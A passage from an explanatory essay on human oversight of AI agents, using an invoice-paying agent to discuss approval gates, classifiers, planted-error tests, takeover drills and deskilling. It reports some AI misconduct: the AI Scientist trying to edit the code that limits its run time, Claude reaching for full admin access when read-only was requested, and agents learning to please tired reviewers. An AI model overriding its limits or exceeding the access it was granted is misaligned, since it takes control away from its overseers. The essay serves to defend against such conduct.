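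Several products that Bengio and colleagues describe already offer different degrees of human involvement. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve an action or hand back control so that the person can change its details. The second option would suit the clerk when the payee is right but the account number is wrong.

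Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. In the formula, a lower error rate makes a gate less valuable, but it takes a long record to show that the rate is low. After 100 runs without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and those runs count only if somebody would have noticed an error. A new model or tool can also make the old record a poor guide. The company could reasonably drop the gate on small payments after a few good months, but those months would be little evidence about the risk of a rare and expensive mistake.

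Older guidance was stricter. In its 2003 human factors standard, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, advised that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. That is one level below an approval gate on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Under this advice, the agent would recommend a payment and the clerk would enter it at the bank. This keeps the clerk in practice, and typing an account number might help the clerk notice that it had changed, but the clerk could copy the agent's wrong number. The experiments on wrong advice give little reason to think stopping at a suggestion would be enough.

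The same standard advised against interrupting people at busy or critical moments and recommended queuing messages automatically. An approval prompt that interrupts the clerk during a phone call is therefore badly timed, even if it comes at the right step of the task.

All three sources give irreversibility or risk as a reason to involve a person, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two recent documents draw heavily on existing company practice and expert judgement, and neither tested one place for a sign-off against another. They are most useful in step one of the procedure, for checking that the company hasn't left a kind of harm off its list.

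### How much automated checks can take over

If people catch so few dangerous calls, a machine could screen the calls instead, as Anthropic argues. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion strongly supports this for ordinary calls. An automatic check needs no clerk time, and in Anthropic's test it missed far fewer of the planted commands than people did. A person could be the better choice only if the check's false alarms were very common or very expensive.

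Such a check is good at catching actions that plainly don't match the request. In one incident from Anthropic's own use, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it. In another case, the classifier stopped the agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs.

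The classifier's accuracy, like a person's, also depends on the information it has. In a two-week test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found that the miss rate can still be much higher when the limits of a task are unclear.

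A classifier that compares the clerk's request with a payment call can't detect that the company paid the same bill last month. To catch the duplicate, the harness needs the payment records but not a language model, because an ordinary program can compare account numbers exactly every time. IMDA likewise recommends fixed rules at the system level over instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions, and reserves model-based checks for risks that are hard to define by rule.

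Such rules could also choose which payments the clerk sees. Suppose they flag ten of the 100 payments, because the account is new or the amount matches a recent one, and those ten contain five of the six errors. At 33 seconds each, the clerk would finish in under six minutes. Half of the payments the clerk sees would be bad, as in the study that produced the 75.8%, so that rate becomes more believable. The clerk would catch about 3.8 errors and wrongly stop fewer than one sound payment.

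A clerk who reviewed all 100 payments would have to detect more than 63% of the errors to do better. That may be possible with 100 payments, but it seems unlikely with 10,000. The rules miss the sixth error, and it reaches the bank without review. The company therefore still has to find out how often that happens, for instance by having the clerk review a few randomly chosen unflagged payments.

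## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and can take over

The calculation for the hundred payments used detection rates from other people's experiments. A company needs rates for its own clerk, screen and agent, and it can't get them from its approval log. Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, the log shows how often people approve, but not how many errors they miss. If two approved payments later turn out to be fraudulent, the company knows about those two misses, but not how many others remain undiscovered.

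Warning signs can still appear in a log. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. But a clerk may get faster by learning where to look, and a clerk who knows the company times reviews can leave the window open longer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well on what is measured.

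To learn more, the company has to create situations where it already knows the right answer. It can plant errors among real requests, stop the agent and have the clerk finish the job, or freeze the task and ask the clerk what is happening.

### Planting known errors

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, each session included one planted dangerous command. Airports routinely test screeners in a similar way, with software that adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted threats. The software was set to add threats to 2.9% of bags.

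The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across about 1,200 of these tests, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% better odds of passing. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The planted images may have been too easy, since some of them look artificial. A company that tests its clerk with clumsy forgeries will likewise overestimate how well the clerk catches real ones.

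To test the clerk, the harness could change one detail in a sound payment request, such as the account number. It has to block the altered payment whatever the clerk decides, then show the clerk the original request for a fresh decision. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who report a threat may relax when the system tells them the threat wasn't a planted test. A clerk who rejects a real fraud could relax in the same way, so somebody should investigate every rejection that wasn't a test.

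The company can also use those investigations to calculate its false rejection rate. The airport had no such rate, because its count of rejected bags included many with oversized bottles or laptops that passengers hadn't taken out. Similarly, a clerk may have a good reason to stop a payment that the company believed was sound.

The company can compare approval points by planting the same kinds of error in the findings, the plan, the payment prompt and the finished work. To test whether attention fades, it should plant the errors at random points in the session and give every reviewer the same number of requests, so that the fastest reviewers don't supply most of the late results.

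Planted errors also change the behaviour they measure. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and airports plant threats partly to counter this. The clerk's detection rate may therefore fall if the company stops planting errors.

A planted request tests only the clerk. A colleague could test the agent, the automatic rules and the clerk together by emailing a forged invoice to the company's mailbox, which would be closer to the airport's covert tests. The company would need a safeguard at the bank in case all three failed.

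### How many errors to plant

Suppose the company plants 50 errors and the clerk catches 10. The best estimate of the detection rate is 20%, but chance has a large effect on a sample this small. A common way to calculate the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

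where $\hat p$ is the share caught, $n$ is the number planted and $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat p = 0.2$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from about 11% to 33%.

That shows that the clerk misses most of the errors, but it may not be enough to decide where to put the gate. In the hundred-payment example, the payment gate caught more errors than plan approval unless its detection rate fell to about 27%, which is inside the interval. If the clerk caught 40 of 200 errors, the interval would narrow to 15–26%, just below 27%.

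Comparing two places takes even more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 40%, the company needs about 80 at each place, or about 290 if the rates are 20% and 30%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the company would learn much less from ten copies of the same forged invoice than from ten different forgeries.

A clerk who reviews twelve payments a week would see about 18 planted errors a year at the airport's rate, so collecting 50 would take almost three years. The company could instead have the clerk review a large batch of old payments in one session, but the clerk would know it was a test and probably look harder. Larger companies can pool the results of several reviewers.

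Ranking individual reviewers takes more data than estimating how well a gate works. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, took about 100 planted items per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, which took 214 items on average. By the last half-year, even 0.7 took 189 items, because most screeners were finding nearly everything and their scores had bunched together. The screeners may have become more skilled, or may have recognised images they had seen before, so a company should keep replacing its planted errors.

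Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break takes little time, but a single miss is poor evidence that someone needs retraining, since even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will sometimes miss one. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports advice to plant errors periodically and share the results anonymously. Anonymity seems fairer when there are few results to judge by.

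### Taking over part-way

The second test is a takeover drill, run on a copy of the company's records. Someone stops the invoice agent after six payments and asks the clerk to finish by hand. The company notes how long this takes, what the clerk has to look up or ask, and what mistakes the clerk makes, such as paying a supplier the agent has already paid.

The clerk may be slow at paying invoices or slow at working out where the agent stopped. To tell which, the company can also time the clerk doing a whole run by hand. If the clerk takes 15 minutes per invoice in that run, the last six should take an hour and a half. If the drill takes two and a half hours, the extra hour probably went on finding out what the agent had done. The list of what the clerk looked up shows what a handover summary should contain.

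The first life-support experiment is a good model for the timing of such drills. Manzey and colleagues tested how participants worked by hand before and after using the aid, with faults of matching type and difficulty, and included a group that never used an aid. People who kept controlling the system by hand got considerably better at it over the session, while those whose machine controlled it for them got slightly worse. These people seemed to have lost very little compared with their own first attempt, but they had also missed the improvement the others gained from practice. A company about to introduce an agent should therefore time its clerks first and, if possible, keep testing a few who still work by hand.

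There is little direct evidence on whether handover summaries help people recover. The drill can test this by giving half of the clerks a summary and the rest only the log. The summary should list which payments are complete, in progress or not started. The harness should generate it from its own log, not from the agent's report.

The evidence on displays is also thin. The 2014 meta-analysis that linked more automation to worse recovery found no sign that the type of display affected the results. However, it had too few experiments to detect much, and it stopped short of concluding that good displays don't help.

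### Freezing the task

A clerk can do well in a drill by reading the log from the beginning, but that may take too long if a payment is about to go out. The third test measures what the clerk already knows. It follows the situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT, which Mica Endsley developed for simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation, usually at a moment the operator can't predict, and hides the screens. The experimenter then asks about the current situation and compares the answers with the simulation's true state. In Endsley's validation studies, people remembered enough to answer, and the interruptions didn't change how they worked.

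For the invoice agent, the questions could be these.

| What the company wants to know | Question | Record to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| What has been done | Which suppliers has the agent paid, and how much? | The harness's log of payments |
| What is pending | Which payments are waiting, and why is one of them on hold? | The queue and the reason for the hold |
| What comes next | If you approve this request, what will the agent do? | The next call in the approved plan |

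Manzey and colleagues asked similar questions in their second experiment. Five people checked everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, and four of them couldn't report what they had seen. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four couldn't recall all the readings they had checked. Ordinary forgetting would have affected both groups, so the questions seem to have separated people who had taken in the readings from people who had only opened them.

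The questions should have actual values as answers, such as the last digits of the account number. It also makes sense to ask them twice, first with the screens hidden and then with the records open, because an office clerk who can find the answer in ten seconds doesn't need to remember it.

### Training with failures

Reviewers who have seen an agent fail may check it more carefully, but this effect can be narrow. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 23 engineering students used an aid that raised an alarm when a life-support system had a fault and then diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check. During training, half of the participants also experienced two faults for which the aid gave no alarm.

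In the test that followed, the aid twice failed to raise an alarm. The first time, 80% of the people who had only received the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms during training. The second time, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training, so the main benefit of the training was that people experienced their first failure when it did no harm.

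When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Experiencing missed alarms had led people to watch for them, but not to check diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

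The clerk's training should therefore include each kind of failure that matters. If it includes only wrong payments, the clerk may never look for a due invoice the agent left out, or doubt a summary that reports a failed transfer as complete.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* was less hopeful, concluding that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. But training with failures is more than simple practice, and in the second life-support experiment, published after the review, people who had already seen the aid fail made fewer errors. Such training probably reduces the problem without removing it. Both experiments tested people within hours of training, so they can't show how often a company should repeat it.

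### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

Training may also have to make up for skills that reviewers lose on the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the routine work, its reviewer has fewer reasons to look for evidence or think of alternatives, and slowly loses practice. Newcomers may never learn the work at all. Reviewers then fall back on shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. As agents improve, people are left with the rare and difficult cases, which they are least prepared to handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

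They also describe how the problem could get worse if developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents will learn to produce more of it, and reviewing will get harder. Planted errors help here too, because they measure review quality independently of approval rates.

The studies behind the argument vary in how much they prove:

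- Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from about 28% before it was introduced to about 22% afterwards. This is the closest evidence to lost skill at work, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.
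- Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people wrote essays, and found weaker connectivity among those who used a language model. People may simply have been doing less of the writing, which doesn't show that they had become worse at judging it.
- In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers described growing distant from code that their agents had written, so that even simple problems became hard to find and fix. Losing touch with one project is different from losing the ability to program.

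None of these studies measured how well people caught an agent's errors before and after months of overseeing it. The life-support students kept their skill at diagnosis, but they used the aid for only two hours. Overseeing agents plausibly erodes skill, but it is still unclear how fast and in which jobs.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. A company that repeats its tests every few months will see whether its own reviewers are getting better or worse.

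Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without the agent, enforced breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks. The life-support experiment gives some evidence for the first of these, since people who carried out repairs by hand improved about as much as people with no aid. Other proposals are to ensure that the reviewer doesn't gain from approving and to drop company targets that reward volume. A clerk whose bonus depends on clearing all the invoices by Friday has a reason to overlook problems. These remedies come mostly from research on other kinds of work, and nobody seems to have tested the whole set on people who oversee agents.

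### When recovery means stopping and undoing

Keeping the clerk in practice only helps if a person could do the agent's job. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs 15 minutes for each, replacing it for a day would take more than 300 people. Recovery then has to mean stopping the agent, finding out what it did, reversing the damage and perhaps paying a few urgent bills by hand, which a person can do without being quick at the whole job.

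Intervening still requires situation awareness. Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they point out that a pause button is useless unless people can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. In their account, timely intervention also depends on knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over it.

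The agent also must not be able to override the stop. Passi and Singh describe tests of the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit on the invoice agent should therefore be somewhere the agent can't edit, such as in the harness or at the bank.

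A company can run a drill for this as well. It starts a fault in a test copy and measures how long the clerk takes to notice it, how long the agent takes to stop, and how much of the damage the clerk can reverse. The number of actions to undo is roughly

$$A = R\,(t_n + t_s)$$

where $R$ is the number of harmful actions per minute, $t_n$ is the time to notice and $t_s$ is the time to stop. If the agent makes two bad payments a minute, and the clerk takes 15 minutes to notice and one to stop it, there are 32 payments to recall. An instant stop button would prevent only two of them, while an alarm that halved the time to notice would prevent 15.

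The drill should include undoing changes, because this can cause new errors. If the clerk restores yesterday's supplier records, a correct address that a colleague entered this morning disappears as well.

### What to change after a bad result

To find out why the detection rate is low, the company can give the clerk the same requests again, with plenty of time and a warning that something is wrong. A clerk who now finds the errors probably missed them through haste or inattention. If the clerk still can't find them, either the screen doesn't show enough or the clerk doesn't know what to look for.

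| Result | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss an error at one gate but catch it at another | The error is hard to see at the first gate | Move the gate |
| Detection falls as the session goes on | There are too many requests | Let rules handle ordinary requests, and shorten sessions |
| Reviewers miss errors even with time and a warning | The screen lacks evidence, or reviewers lack knowledge | Show the missing facts, or choose a reviewer who knows the work |
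| Reviewers open the evidence but can't report it | They look without comparing | Put the conflicting facts side by side, and train with failures |
| Reviewers catch errors but fail the takeover drill | They can judge the work but not do it | Schedule manual work and improve the handover, or plan to stop and undo |
| Detection stays low after several changes | A person can't do this job reliably | Stop relying on the person |

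The company should change one thing at a time and then plant new errors, since the clerk will remember the old ones.

To stop relying on the clerk, the company has to assume the gate catches no errors and ask whether it could accept the losses. If not, it needs a limit on the total the agent can pay, an exact check of account numbers, or an agent that cannot make payments. The clerk can still make decisions that depend on knowledge only someone in the company would have, such as whether to pay a supplier during a dispute. If the company keeps the failed gate instead, the clerk becomes what Passi and Singh call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for payments the clerk had little chance of stopping.
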